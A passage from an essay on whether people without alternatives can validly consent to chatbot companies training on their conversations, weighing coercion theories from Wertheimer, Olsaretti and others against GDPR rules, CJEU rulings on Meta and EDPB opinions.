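| Moral: what the company owes | Offer, unless it owes him an answer | Depends on whether her reliance gives her a claim |

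The statistical baseline is the least reliable. It classifies the slave owner's proposal as an offer, and in commerce it can have the opposite fault of classifying an offer as a threat. According to a 2026 course handout, Harry Frankfurt objects that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, yet is only making them a poorer offer. A free service that starts asking for data looks a lot like that merchant.

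The expected baseline seems to distinguish sensibly between the worker and the tenant, but the merchant's regular customers also expected the old price. A company could also avoid the charge by telling everyone at sign-up that the terms may change at any time, which would lower their expectations without treating them any better.

When the usual course of events and the moral one diverge, Nozick uses whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the moral one, so the owner is threatening him. This rule goes against the chatbot company, because the worker and the tenant both prefer the usual course, in which they get answers without training. But the merchant's customers also prefer the old prices, so the rule goes against the merchant too. Followers of Nozick who want to defend changed terms therefore need a different rule, and most have adopted Wertheimer's, which takes what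 the person has a right to as the baseline. Wertheimer does accept, though, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, that several baselines are useful and that the choice depends on what is at issue in the claim.

The moral baseline explains familiar cases well, such as why an employer coerces with "sleep with me or I will fire you" but not with "do your job or I will fire you". Its critics reply that a police officer who shouts "drop the gun or I will shoot" is also coercing someone, and is right to do so. They add that a definition that already includes wrongness can't explain why coercion is wrong. This second objection matters here because people who already think the company owes the tenant its help will see a threat, and people who think it doesn't will see an offer. The test gives neither side a reason to change its mind, though it does show that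 they disagree about what the company owes the tenant.

### What a chatbot company owes

The state is the most obvious party to owe the tenant help, and she may well have a right to a lawyer that her government is failing to honour. On the standard view, this doesn't turn the company's offer into a threat, because what matters is whether the party making the proposal owes the help. Millum and Garnett make the same point about poor research participants, whose government, or the world at large, may be violating their rights by leaving them poor. They make an exception for research by or on behalf of a government, which may have its own duties to the people it studies. Similarly, if the legal aid office that turned the tenant away owed her help, and it put a chatbot on its website that required consent to training, it would be withholding what it owed her. The office could therefore be coercing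 her, even though a company offering the same terms would not be.

A private party can owe help too. Wertheimer's example is a lifeguard who demands a large payment before rescuing a swimmer. The swimmer is better off paying than drowning, but worse off than he has a right to be, because the lifeguard's job is to save him. The company has no such job, but many people believe that even a passer-by must save a life when doing so is very easy. If they are right, the duty plausibly covers part of what the worker needs: a warning that his numbers are dangerous, that he should ask a pharmacist about the painkiller, and that certain symptoms mean he should go to an emergency room. A company that had this warning ready and withheld it until he allowed training would be threatening him. The duty hardly extends to a finished legal defence, which takes more work and isn't needed to save the tenant's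 life.

It is harder to say whether a company comes to owe people help because they depend on it. Wertheimer mentions doctors who threaten to abandon a patient unless she joins a study as one of the rare cases in which researchers could coerce. A doctor does wrong by making this threat because he took on duties towards her when he accepted her as a patient. The company is like the doctor in some ways, since it invited the tenant to bring her problem and stored her papers, and she may have stopped ringing other legal charities because the draft was going well. In other ways it is like the merchant, since it never agreed to act as her lawyer and she can leave whenever she likes.

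The most defensible answer seems to be that the tenant's dependence gives her a claim to something less than continued advice. The company should give people notice before changing the terms partway through a task, and it should let them take their existing work with them. On this view, a company that announced in June that it would require consent to training from August would be making a worse offer, but one that locked the tenant's draft on day six and demanded her consent in exchange would be threatening to withhold her own work.

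A promise creates a clearer duty. In July, OpenAI promised not to train on conversations that used connected medical records, which arguably gave users a claim against such training while the promise stood. If OpenAI had later told them to allow training on those conversations or lose access to them, it would have been threatening to break that promise. Its November change may be objectionable, but it isn't coercion, because users can still refuse without losing anything.

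Some philosophers think the offer view excuses powerful parties too readily, even when they owe nothing. David Zimmerman, in *Coercive Wage Offers*, holds that an offer can coerce if the person making it is also keeping the other from something better. The Stanford entry illustrates this with an employer who pays a destitute islander a pittance and prevents anyone from building a boat to leave. A chatbot company would be in that position if, say, it stopped users from exporting their files so that they could not move to a competitor. The high price of lawyers does not by itself put the company in that position. Joan McGregor's account covers more cases because she looks at bargaining power instead of baselines. She holds that a stronger party coerces a weaker one if the weaker party depends on it, it has influence over whether she suffers some serious evil, and it takes advantage of this.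 On her account, a company with a monopoly on free legal help could coerce the tenant without breaking any promise or duty. As of 2026, competition between chatbots with different terms protects the tenant, but that could change.

### Coercion that leaves consent intact

Millum and Garnett accept Wertheimer's test for the kind of coercion that makes consent invalid. Their other kind of coercion, subjection to another's will, has three conditions. First, a person does what another party wants because it is his only way of avoiding something he finds unacceptable. Second, the other party got him to do it by helping to make it his only way, and making an offer counts as helping. Third, the other party has motives that he doesn't share.

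Millum and Garnett's example closest to conversation training is an invented study of people with HIV. Researchers give participants free antiretroviral drugs and use their samples and anonymised medical records to investigate immune disorders. Many participants have no insurance and could not get the drugs elsewhere. A participant who has no interest in the research, and joins because he would otherwise probably die, is serving the researchers' project under subjection. Millum and Garnett think his consent is valid and the study permissible, and probably praiseworthy, because the treatment benefits him far more than the subjection harms him. They still count the subjection as a harm to be weighed like any other.

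The companies' current terms are also acceptable on this account. The worker can refuse training and still get his answer, so allowing it is not his only way of avoiding anything, and the first condition is not met. If refusing ended access everywhere, the first two conditions would be met, and the third would depend on his attitude. If he is glad to help chatbots explain kidney results to the next person, he shares part of the company's purpose and is subject to it only to a small degree. But suppose the tenant knows that landlords use the same chatbot to write eviction notices, hates the idea of improving it for them, and agrees because her deadline is on Friday. She gains from the deal but has still had to work for something she opposes. Unlike Wertheimer's test, Millum and Garnett's account allows for that complaint.

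It seems odd to say that the offer itself creates the harm, because if the company shut down its service, the tenant's subjection would end and she would be worse off. *Payment in challenge studies* rejects the charge for this reason, since an offer of fair payment widens a person's range of reasonable choices. But Millum and Garnett don't say that the harm outweighs the benefit. They say that researchers who make such offers should compensate people amply for the harm. They also find that a bigger payment doesn't increase subjection, which depends on how bad the alternative is, so cutting the $100 wouldn't help anyone.

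Researchers can avoid subjection by recruiting only people who have acceptable alternatives, but then the poorest lose the benefits of taking part. A chatbot company seldom faces this dilemma. It can give the tenant an acceptable alternative by answering her without training on what she writes. She loses nothing by this, and the company gives up only one person's data.

The more serious challenge is to the claim that subjection leaves consent valid. The philosopher Alex London objected that if people have a right not to be subjected to another's will, then every case of subjection violates a right and meets Wertheimer's rights condition. Millum and Garnett (2020), in *Response to Open Peer Commentaries*, answer that this would make the HIV study impermissible, which they find plainly wrong. Their answer is persuasive for a study that keeps people alive, but it helps less with middling cases,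 because they also concede that some particularly egregious subjection may violate rights and undermine consent, without saying where that begins. Training on a conversation is probably far from egregious for the worker, but it might not be for someone describing abuse to the only listener she has.

Kiener (2019), in *Consent, Threats, and Offers*, attacks the offer view more directly. In his example, the police are about to investigate Peter for a drug crime. Roger, who runs a clinical trial and had nothing to do with the investigation, can destroy a crucial piece of evidence, and offers to do so if Peter enrols. This is not a threat, because if Peter declines, Roger will do nothing, as he has every right to. Yet Kiener thinks Peter's consent is invalid, because Roger is misusing his power over Peter and has no reasonable grounds for making the destruction of the evidence depend on enrolment.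 If so, some genuine offers invalidate consent, and Wertheimer and Miller's slogan is false as a general rule.

This case may be persuasive largely because Roger is offering to commit a crime. A chatbot company offers a legitimate service, and a free service is much more closely connected to the data that improves it than a drug trial is to a police file. Still, anyone persuaded by Kiener has to ask what a company demands in exchange for its help, and whether the demand is related to that help. Asking the worker to let the company learn from his kidney question would be easier to justify on those grounds than asking for every conversation he has ever had.

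### Agreements that pass the test

If the offer passes Wertheimer's test, it follows only that nobody coerced the worker. He may not have known that the company trained on conversations, and then the absence of a threat doesn't show that he agreed to it. People who hold the offer view also accept that the terms may be unfair. Wertheimer thought that paying research participants too little might exploit them, and *Payment in challenge studies* argues that the problem with offers to disadvantaged people is that they are too small, not too large.

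## The view that people without alternatives cannot consent freely

Wertheimer asked whether the other party proposes to do something wrong, but other philosophers look at the options open to the person choosing. They think that someone with only one bearable option does not choose voluntarily, even if everyone around her behaves properly. If they are right, a chatbot company can respect all of the warehouse worker's rights and still not get his voluntary agreement.

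### Forced without a threat

Olsaretti's *Freedom, Force and Choice* (1998) developed this idea as a criticism of Nozick, who defended the free market on the ground that people enter its bargains voluntarily. A labourer might, for example, take a dangerous, badly paid job because he would otherwise starve. According to Hirose's review of her later book, *Liberty, Desert, and the Market*, Olsaretti attributes the following reasoning to Nozick. The employer acts within his rights, so he infringes none of the labourer's. He therefore doesn't make the labourer unfree, so the labourer acts voluntarily.

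Olsaretti rejects the last step because she thinks freedom and voluntariness are different. *The Concept of Voluntariness* (Colburn 2008) retells her example. Daisy lives in a city surrounded by desert. She is free to go, since nobody stops her, but she stays because she would die on the way, so her staying is not voluntary. Wendy lives contentedly behind a fence she could never get through. She is unfree, but she stays voluntarily because the fence is not her reason for staying.

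Olsaretti defines a choice as non-voluntary if and only if the person makes it because she has no acceptable alternative. The standard for "acceptable" is objective, roughly one of well-being, so a man who thinks champagne is the only acceptable drink still drinks it voluntarily. The lack of alternatives must also be the reason for the choice, so a labourer who would have taken his job even with acceptable alternatives takes it voluntarily.

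The person's beliefs also count, since people act on the options they think they have. Colburn imagines a bank manager, Hilda, who opens the safe for a robber because she thinks his gun is loaded. She acts non-voluntarily even though the gun is empty. Colburn also proposes that refusing is unacceptable only if it would seriously harm the person, or people whose well-being she treats as her own. An option doesn't become unacceptable just because another is much better. Olsaretti agrees that information matters, but thinks the moral character of the options should count as well as the harm.

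De Jasay objects in *Trying the Free Market. Part II* that, on this account, a person can be forced without anyone forcing them. Olsaretti accepts this implication. For her, the robber's victim and the labourer are alike in the respect that matters, because each acts to avoid something unacceptable.

G. A. Cohen had used a similar idea in *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983), which examines Marx's claim that capitalism forces workers to sell their labour. Cohen holds that circumstances can force a person to do something when he has no reasonable or acceptable alternative, even if he has terrible ones. In his best-known example, ten people are locked in a room with one heavy key, and whoever picks it up can leave, but nobody else can. Legal aid is a little like that room, because the tenant might have got the office's last appointment by ringing a day earlier, but then somebody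 else would have gone without. The example shows why scarcity isn't the fault of the people who end up in it. It doesn't settle whether a particular person's consent is valid, because that depends on what she could have done.

Joseph Raz set a more demanding standard in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Davradou and Wood's *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (2000) lists his conditions for an autonomous life as appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence. Raz imagines a man trapped in a pit with enough food to survive, who can decide when to eat and sleep but has no important choices. Raz's standard applies to whole lives, and a person whose life falls short of it can still make a particular agreement. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, thinks an adequate range is considerably harder to achieve than people suppose. If he is right,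 requiring such a range for valid consent would mean that very few people could consent to anything. Olsaretti's definition is more useful here because it applies to one choice at a time.

Her own conclusion in her reply to Colburn, though, is that we may hold people responsible for the costs of a choice only if they made it voluntarily. To conclude that the worker's consent is invalid, one has to add the premise that valid consent must be voluntary in her sense, not just free from coercion.

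### What recruiters and villagers said

Sociologists reached a similar position by studying who joins medical research. Fisher's *Expanding the frame of voluntariness in informed consent* (2013) introduced the term "structural coercion" for the pressure that circumstances put on people to enrol in studies. Her earlier paper, *Ready to recruit or ready to consent populations*, described people who join trials because they have no better alternatives. They may join to protect themselves from a danger that poverty has created. For example, an uninsured man may know exactly how a drug trial differs from treatment and still join because it is his best way of seeing a doctor.

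Kingori (2015), in *The ‘empty choice’*, studied the people who recruit research participants. Between 2007 and 2014 she spent long periods at two unnamed research sites, in East and West Africa. She accompanied nurses, doctors and fieldworkers, interviewed 42 people at length and ran 11 focus groups. She also hired an illustrator who didn't know the sites to draw scenes from the staff's work, and had the drawings altered until the staff broadly agreed they were accurate.

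One drawing shows a mother about to join a long queue at a government clinic, where a single exhausted nurse is vaccinating babies. The vaccine may run out before the mother reaches the front. On the same grounds, a research clinic with comfortable chairs sees mothers immediately. Kingori suggested adding a fieldworker who invites the mother to enrol her child. The staff objected that this made them look coercive, and the final version emphasises the surroundings instead.

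A research nurse told Kingori that nobody had made the women join, but wondered whether they had really chosen, since it was "life or death out there if they are not with us". A doctor said that patients who had to go back to the government hospital looked at staff as if being sent away to die. Kingori calls this an "empty choice". A mother can refuse, but refusing leaves her with so much less that her freedom to refuse is worth very little.

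Not all the staff agreed. A principal investigator said that nobody would take the right to choose away from rich Americans and Europeans, so nobody should take it from poor Africans, and proposed paying participants a local wage. A more sceptical fieldworker said that giving people a choice doesn't stop bad things from happening to them but makes those things "their fault for not asking the right questions or reading the fine print". The same criticism applies to a company that relies on a setting the worker never saw.

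Kingori's evidence shows how staff judged the mothers' choices, not how the mothers saw them. The fieldworkers also had a reason to favor a drawing that cleared them of pressuring the mothers.

*Structural coercion in the context of community engagement in global health research* (Nyirenda, Sariola and colleagues, 2020) examines community engagement, the meetings and volunteer work through which researchers try to inform people and give them a say. Nyirenda spent three months around three projects in southern Malawi: a study in urban schools, a malaria trial in villages and a study of tuberculosis patients at a hospital. The team held 43 interviews and 17 focus groups with participants, staff, community leaders and people who had not joined.

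The engagement sometimes added to the pressure. Because researchers worked with government officials, some villagers thought the research was a government programme, and one said that "one cannot refuse". Some village leaders used threats. According to one participant, a chief told people not to go to the health facility if they didn't comply and then caught malaria. Another leader threatened to leave people off the list for relief items if they missed meetings.

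Nyirenda and colleagues call all of this structural coercion, but the term covers several different problems. The chiefs made ordinary threats, which Wertheimer's test would count as coercion. The villagers who mistook the research for a government programme lacked information. The purest case of pressure from circumstances is the mother of a participant in the urban study. She said that people who refuse do so out of ignorance, because participants get better help when they are sick. She doesn't sound as if she feels forced. The study gives good evidence that poverty draws people into research, but weaker evidence that poverty alone makes their consent invalid.

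### The patient with one operation

Like the man with appendicitis, a woman who will die of cancer without an operation has no acceptable alternative to it. She agrees for that reason, so her choice is non-voluntary on Olsaretti's definition. If valid consent had to be voluntary in that sense, the surgeon would not be allowed to operate, a conclusion almost nobody accepts.

Wilkinson, in *Exploitation in International Paid Surrogacy Arrangements*, calls a surgeon's offer to a patient with no acceptable alternative the decisive counter-example to the idea that lacking such alternatives is enough to undermine consent. He points out that the offer is irresistible precisely because it is so good for the patient. Steel and Wendler (2022), in *Distinguishing appropriate from inappropriate conditions on research participation*, use a similar case to argue that voluntariness means freedom from coercion.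 *Exploitation, Criminalization, and Pecuniary Trade in the Organs of Living People* supports this view by arguing that desperate circumstances cannot coerce anyone, because they are not agents and only agents have duties to breach.

The objection refutes the general claim that people without alternatives can't give valid consent. A narrower claim about training might still be true if training differs from the operation in a relevant way.

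### Agreements that serve the person

One could concede that the patient's consent isn't voluntary but say that the surgeon may operate anyway. *Voluntariness*, part of a legal text on a Louisiana State University website, takes roughly this view, holding that consent to care is truly voluntary only when refusing it would be reasonable, and that informed consent means less as the treatment becomes more clearly necessary. Doctors still treat patients who could not reasonably refuse.

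Wilkinson reports a case from the philosopher Janet Radcliffe Richards that supports the concession. Kidnappers take a child and demand a ransom. The parents' agreement to pay is clearly coerced, but it would be preposterous for the police to stop the payment on the ground that the consent was invalid. We call consent invalid to protect the person who gives it, and doing so here would leave the parents worse off.

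The patient's agreement still has to count for something, since the surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses. The natural suggestion is that agreement made out of necessity permits only acts that serve the person who agrees. It would then permit the AI to explain the worker's blood test and help with the tenant's draft, but not to train on their conversations, because training does little for either of them.

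But if the company made training a condition of getting an answer, the worker would be choosing a package that served him as a whole. Radcliffe Richards defends consent to packages. Someone who dislikes losing a kidney but sells it to pay for her children's schooling has decided that going without the schooling is worse. By that reasoning, the worker could validly accept training in return for the answer, so the suggestion by itself doesn't rule out making training a condition.

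The kidnapping case suggests a way to resist this result. The parents may pay, but their payment doesn't give the kidnappers a right to the money. Similarly, one could hold that the tenant should be able to accept the company's terms, but that her acceptance doesn't give the company permission to train on her conversations. This protects her without taking an option away. But the comparison is imperfect because the kidnappers took the child, whereas the company isn't evicting anyone. Critics of the company still have to explain what it did wrong by setting those terms.

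### A further use that the help does not need

An operation treats the patient who consents to it, but training on a worker's conversation happens after he has his answer and does not improve that answer. Requiring him to consent to training is more like a surgeon refusing to save a patient's life unless she also lets him use her tissue in unrelated research.

The Louisiana text makes a related distinction. A patient who couldn't reasonably have rejected all treatment may still say that she would have chosen a different one. Similarly, the worker can't reasonably do without an answer but could have preferred one that didn't involve training on the conversation. *Contemporary human rights violations in female sterilization care* (2025) describes a more serious case, which it calls "constrained market consent". A woman who is fully informed and has been offered no incentive agrees to sterilisation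 because she has no other way to limit her fertility. The procedure meets that need, but it is permanent, which she may not have wanted.

American regulators have ruled on a case very similar to requiring people to allow training on their conversations in order to use an AI. Some clinical trials offer patients a chance of medical benefit but admit only those who let researchers keep leftover blood or tissue for future studies. The office in the Department of Health and Human Services that oversees research on people decided that this condition is coercive when the future studies may be unrelated to the trial. The review board for the National Institutes of Health's own research changed its rules to comply.

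Steel and Wendler think the ruling is mistaken. They point out that trials impose many conditions that aren't needed to answer the scientific question. Participants have to take off their wedding rings before an MRI, for their own safety. They may have to come to one of five clinics on weekday mornings, because letting them choose among fifty clinics at any hour would cost far more. Steel and Wendler consider a condition appropriate if it promotes the ethical requirements of research, which include producing social value, without conflicting with any of them. Requiring participants to donate leftover samples often meets that standard. Nobody has a right to join a trial without meeting its appropriate conditions, so imposing them isn't coercive.

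A chatbot company could argue similarly that training on the worker's conversation will help the next person with a bad kidney result. That is a fair point, but the requirements Steel and Wendler use to illustrate their view include independent review, which the worker's chatbot doesn't get. They also concede that researchers can usually make donation optional when they don't need samples from nearly everyone. In the studies they cite, between 4% and 40% of people would refuse. A company with hundreds of millions of users will seldom need conversations from those who object. It would have a better case if it couldn't otherwise afford to give free answers, because Steel and Wendler accept saving money as a legitimate reason for some conditions.

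### Who caused the scarcity

Wilkinson explains the surgery case by asking why the person lacks options. The cancer patient lacks them because of bad luck. If an assailant threatens to kill you unless you give a kidney to his sister, your options are as narrow as the cancer patient's, but your consent is invalid, even if the transplant surgeon doesn't know about the threat. Wilkinson thinks some poverty is more like the threat than the cancer. If a government knowingly leaves women destitute by failing in its obligations, a woman's consent to carry a baby for a foreign couple may be defective even though the couple didn't cause her poverty.

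The worker's kidney trouble may be bad luck, but his lack of insurance may be unjust. The tenant lacks a lawyer partly because the legal aid office turned her away, perhaps after funding cuts that no just government would have made. If so, her agreement to training may be defective even though the company did nothing to her. But the same would be true of almost any job or loan she accepted that month. Wilkinson accepts this and concludes that paid surrogacy is probably no worse in this respect than many other paid activities. His account can distinguish poverty from cancer, but it gives no reason to object to training more than to other things poor people agree to. It would also make the validity of her consent depend on a judgement about public spending that neither she nor the company is in a position to make.

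Olsaretti's explanation focuses on the terms of the offer. Bornschein (2022), in *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?*, reports Olsaretti's exchange with Gordon Barnes, who imagines a man lost in a desert meeting someone who offers to let him follow her out. He has no alternative, but there is no injustice. Olsaretti agrees, and compares this guide with one who will lead him out only if he signs a contract to work for her at subsistence wages for ten years. The second guide is "intentionally and avoidably contributing" to a forced choice. Bornschein objects that the traveller has no alternative because he is lost, which isn't the guide's doing. That is true, but the second guide decides what he must accept to get out, and she could have asked for nothing.

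This explains what might be wrong with requiring permission to train in return for answers, even if the company didn't cause the worker's lack of alternatives. A company that answers him whether or not he allows training is like Barnes's guide. A company that answers only people who allow it is more like Olsaretti's, although it asks for much less than ten years of labour, and answering takes more resources than letting someone follow you. The company also gains from his lack of alternatives, since he tells a chatbot about his drinking partly because he has no doctor to tell. Surgeons gain from illness too, and few people think that makes their patients' consent invalid. The gain becomes objectionable when the company uses the worker's lack of alternatives to get permission he would otherwise refuse.

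### When refusal is free

On the companies' current terms, Olsaretti's definition gives the same result as Wertheimer's test. Lack of an acceptable alternative to training isn't why the worker left the setting on. He probably didn't know about the setting, which is a problem of information, not of poverty. For the tenant, losing her saved chats on Gemini falls well short of the serious harm that Colburn requires.

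The exception is the user who agrees because he mistakenly thinks refusing will lock him out. Nobody has coerced him on Wertheimer's test, but he is in Hilda's position, so his agreement is non-voluntary on Olsaretti's definition. On her account, some users can agree voluntarily only if they know they will still get the answer if they refuse.

If every usable free chatbot demanded training, the two views would disagree much more sharply, because on Olsaretti's definition anyone who agreed only to get essential help would be agreeing non-voluntarily, whether or not the company owed them that help. But if the worker would gladly have let the company learn from his question anyway, his agreement would be voluntary. Colburn says a person with a second sufficient reason for acting isn't acting only to avoid an unacceptable alternative. The tenant who hates the idea of improving a chatbot that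 landlords use would be agreeing to the same terms non-voluntarily. The company couldn't tell these two users apart unless it let people refuse.

### The cost of treating poor people's consent as void

Rules that void poor people's agreements can hurt them. Bornschein argues that if contracts don't bind people who had no acceptable alternative, the extremely poor can't make binding contracts even with each other. He cites the economists Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo, who trace the high interest that moneylenders charge poor borrowers to the lack of reliable, cheap contract enforcement. Where lenders can't count on repayment, credit is expensive and starting a business is very hard.

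A company that couldn't rely on the consent of people in scarcity would have to identify them first. It might ask the worker whether he has insurance before letting him type in his results, which would be intrusive and easy to get wrong. Or it might stop serving free users because they are too much trouble. The principal investigator's complaint to Kingori would then apply, because richer people would keep a choice that poorer people had lost.

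The company could instead keep answering everyone and exclude all medical and legal conversations from training. This is much better for the worker today, but later models might serve people like him worse. OpenAI already excludes conversations in clinics' workspaces by default, so personal accounts are among the places where a model could learn how people without a doctor describe their symptoms and what they take for the pain. How much such conversations improve a model is hard to judge from outside the company.

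Most of these problems come from the broad version of the view, on which a lack of alternatives makes consent invalid whatever the terms. If consent fails only when people must allow training to get essential help, the company doesn't have to identify anybody or exclude any subject. It can answer the worker whether or not he permits training, and accept his permission if he gives it. Chokshi and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers running trials in poor countries make clear, repeatedly, that people will get health care whether or not they take part.

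The narrow version still has a drawback if the company depends on the data to pay for free answers. It might then shorten those answers, limit how many each person gets, or charge for them, and the worker would be among the first to lose out. If users refuse about as often as people refuse to let researchers reuse their samples, the company would keep most of its data and have little reason to do this. But the worker's need is urgent, and a free answer on unfair terms may still be better for him than no answer.

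## The view that consent is free only if the service does not depend on it

European law already contains something close to the narrow rule that a company may not require people to accept training in order to get help they need. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, covers companies anywhere that offer services to people in the EU. The United Kingdom kept nearly the same consent rules after leaving the EU. Lawyers applying the GDPR ask what a person would have lost by refusing and whether the service needed her data, not whether poverty forced her to agree. They can usually answer those two questions without knowing her income.

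### What makes consent free under the GDPR

Article 4(11) of the GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" sign of a person's wishes, expressed by a statement or a clear affirmative action. The warehouse worker only left the training setting on, which is not a statement or an affirmative action. In the EU, a company with an opt-out default therefore can't claim that he consented, though it may claim another legal basis for training.

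The regulation's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at its start, clarify what "freely" means. Under Recital 42, consent is not free if the person has no genuine choice, or can't refuse or withdraw "without detriment". Recital 43 warns against relying on consent where there is a clear imbalance between the parties, and gives public authorities as its example. Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC, gives employers as another example, because staff may fear the consequences of saying no.

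Under Article 7(4) of the GDPR, regulators and courts deciding whether consent was free must take "utmost account" of whether a service depended on consent to processing that it didn't need. GDPR.eu's *Recital 43 Freely given consent* is stricter and presumes that such consent is not free. This leaves companies some room, since recitals guide interpretation but aren't binding by themselves.

These rules avoid the problem of the patient who has only one operation open to her, because they target data uses that the service doesn't need. A company may process ordinary data without consent if its contract with the user requires it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) reads this narrowly. The processing must be "objectively indispensable" to what the company has promised, not merely useful or mentioned in the contract. Reading the tenant's lease to draft her defence meets this test,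 but training on it afterwards does not.

The worker's question falls under a stricter rule, Article 9, which prohibits processing health and other sensitive data unless a listed exception applies. For a consumer chatbot the obvious exception is explicit consent, which the company would need even to answer him. He can give that consent freely, because nobody can interpret his kidney results without using them. Training is a separate purpose and needs separate consent. The company can't easily avoid the ban by arguing that most of what he typed was harmless, because the CJEU has held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban.

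### Dominant firms and the equivalent alternative

The leading case on conditional consent is Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt, which the CJEU decided in July 2023. Germany's competition authority had objected in 2019 to Facebook's terms, under which Meta collected data about users from its other services and from outside websites and apps, and linked it to their accounts. A German court asked the CJEU whether users could freely consent to this when Meta dominated the market for social networks.

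The judges held that a company's dominance doesn't by itself make consent invalid. It is still an important factor, because users may be unable to refuse without detriment and because the company can more easily impose terms that the service doesn't need. Users must therefore be free to refuse each unnecessary processing operation without giving up the service altogether. The company has to offer them, "if necessary for an appropriate fee, an equivalent alternative" without that processing, and prove that anyone who agreed did so freely.

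On Wertheimer's test, a company that owes the worker nothing violates no right of his by refusing to answer. European law changes this result by giving users something like a right to the service even if they refuse to let their conversations be used for training. If legal rights count towards the baseline, a company that locks the tenant out for refusing is threatening her if she lives in Lyon but only making her an offer if she lives in Ohio. Followers of Wertheimer might reply that only moral rights count, but then they have to say whether the European rule recognises a moral claim or creates one.

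After the ruling, Meta began offering Europeans a choice between paying for Facebook and Instagram and accepting targeted advertising. Data protection authorities in the Netherlands, Norway and Hamburg asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, whether consent given on those terms was valid. The EDPB's *Opinion 08/2024 on Valid Consent in the Context of Consent or Pay Models* (2024) concluded that in most cases it would not be valid if large platforms offered only those two options. The opinion is non-binding, as the law firm Hunton's *EDPB Issues Opinion on Pay or Consent Models* points out, but the regulators who enforce the GDPR wrote it. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million over the same choice, under a separate law, the Digital Markets Act.

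The Board rejected the argument that people who dislike the terms can use another company's service, because their freedom would then depend on what competitors offered. The worker could take his numbers to Claude, but the Board would look only at what the company itself offers him.

The Board also thought detriment more likely when people rely on a service for essential information, and when a company adds the choice after years of offering the service free to everyone. The tenant who is shown new terms on day six, with a half-written defence in her account, is in a similar position, though she has relied on the service for days rather than years. But the Board was writing about advertising on large platforms, and some of its reasons don't fit a chatbot. People stay on a social network because their friends are there, whereas the tenant can paste her lease into a rival chatbot and lose perhaps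 an hour.

### A fee for someone who has no money

The fee is the hardest part of the ruling to apply to people with few resources. The legal scholar Kuenzler, in *Meta's peculiar acumen*, reads the judgment as allowing dominant companies to sell a paid version to users who reject the processing of their data. A chatbot company could then offer its service for free to people who allow training and charge everyone else €10 a month.

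The tenant can get the chatbot's draft free or pay €10 to keep her conversations out of training. She can't pay her rent this month, so she will take the free draft whatever she thinks of training. The fee looks appropriate because it is far less than any lawyer would charge, but she is comparing it with a free draft. Her landlord, who uses the same chatbot to write to her, can easily afford the fee. One price for everybody would therefore put the tenant's conversations into the training data and keep the landlord's out.

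The EDPB saw this danger and warned against making data protection "a premium feature reserved for the wealthy or the well-off". It told companies to decide case by case whether to charge and how much, taking the users' position into account, and not to set a fee that effectively stops people from refusing. But the CJEU had expressly mentioned a fee, so the Board couldn't forbid one. It also gave no figure, and any fee will be too high for somebody. A company could waive the fee for poor users, but it would have to ask for proof of income, and so collect more sensitive information to protect the data it already had.

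The Board suggested a third option, free of charge and with less processing. For a social network, this might be advertising matched to the page rather than the person. A chatbot company could show adverts that ignore what the tenant has written, or limit how many messages she can send in a day.

The company couldn't simply give the tenant a worse chatbot if she refused. The Board treats an alternative as equivalent if it differs only because the company can't use the data, and a company can answer her just as well without training on her lease. Gemini users who refuse training also lose saved chats, which is hard to defend by that standard because a company can store a conversation without training on it. A daily limit might also fail unless it applied equally to people who agreed.

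None of the three main chatbot companies had such a fee in December 2026. The question would become urgent if a company decided that refusals were costing it too much.

### Training without consent

All of this matters only if the company relies on consent. The GDPR also allows processing that is necessary for a company's "legitimate interests", unless the person's interests or fundamental rights outweigh them. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, writes that AI providers often rely on this ground for training and that its use for this purpose has been legally disputed. OpenAI's privacy policy for Europe relies on it. The legal question is then whether the company's interest outweighs the tenant's, and nobody has to show that she agreed. Her lack of a lawyer counts only as one factor in that balance, if a regulator considers it.

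The CJEU also considered legitimate interests in the Meta case. It accepted that improving a product might qualify, but doubted that this could justify Meta's processing, given its scale, its effect on users and the fact that they could not reasonably expect it. It also said that Facebook being free did not mean users should expect personalised advertising without their consent. A chatbot company has a better case in one respect, because it trains on what people typed into its own service and not on their activity elsewhere on the web, but people also tell chatbots things they would not post on Facebook.

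In December 2024 the Board applied the test to AI in Opinion 28/2024. It accepted that building a conversational assistant can be a legitimate interest, provided the company needs personal data to do it and has weighed what people would expect. The company can tip the balance in its favour with safeguards, such as an opt-out that goes further than the law requires or a delay between telling people and starting to train. The opinion did not cover how the rules on health data apply to training.

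In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court in Cologne, Germany, refused a consumer association's request to block Meta's plan to train its models on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram. The court found that Meta had a legitimate interest, could not achieve its aim as well by less intrusive means, and had given users the chance to object or make their posts private. Its examination was brief because the proceedings were expedited.

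The Cologne ruling helps a company much less with the worker's conversation, because he never published anything. Article 9 has an exception for sensitive data that a person has "manifestly made public", but the CJEU limits this to data the person has explicitly chosen to make accessible to an unlimited number of people. Legitimate interests are not among Article 9's exceptions. On the current text, a company that trains on his kidney results in the EU therefore seems to need his explicit consent, unless it removes or anonymises the health data first.

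The tenant's lease and her landlord's texts are ordinary data, so a company may be able to train on them without asking her. She could lose her home if the wrong person learned about her brother, but she has the weaker protection because Article 9 covers only certain subjects and housing is not one of them.

### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may soon amend the GDPR to let companies develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests. The Commission proposed this in November 2025 as a new article in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Governments at first resisted, and Agence Europe (2026), a news service, reported in April that they opposed the article in their latest draft. The EU's data protection authorities had accepted it in February on condition that it came with safeguards.

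The governments then changed their minds, and on 21 October they agreed a common position that includes a revised version, Article 88bis. According to Cornelißen, companies could develop and run AI systems on the basis of legitimate interests, without consent, but would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned. They could not deliberately collect health data for training. They would have to delete any they found in the training data or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

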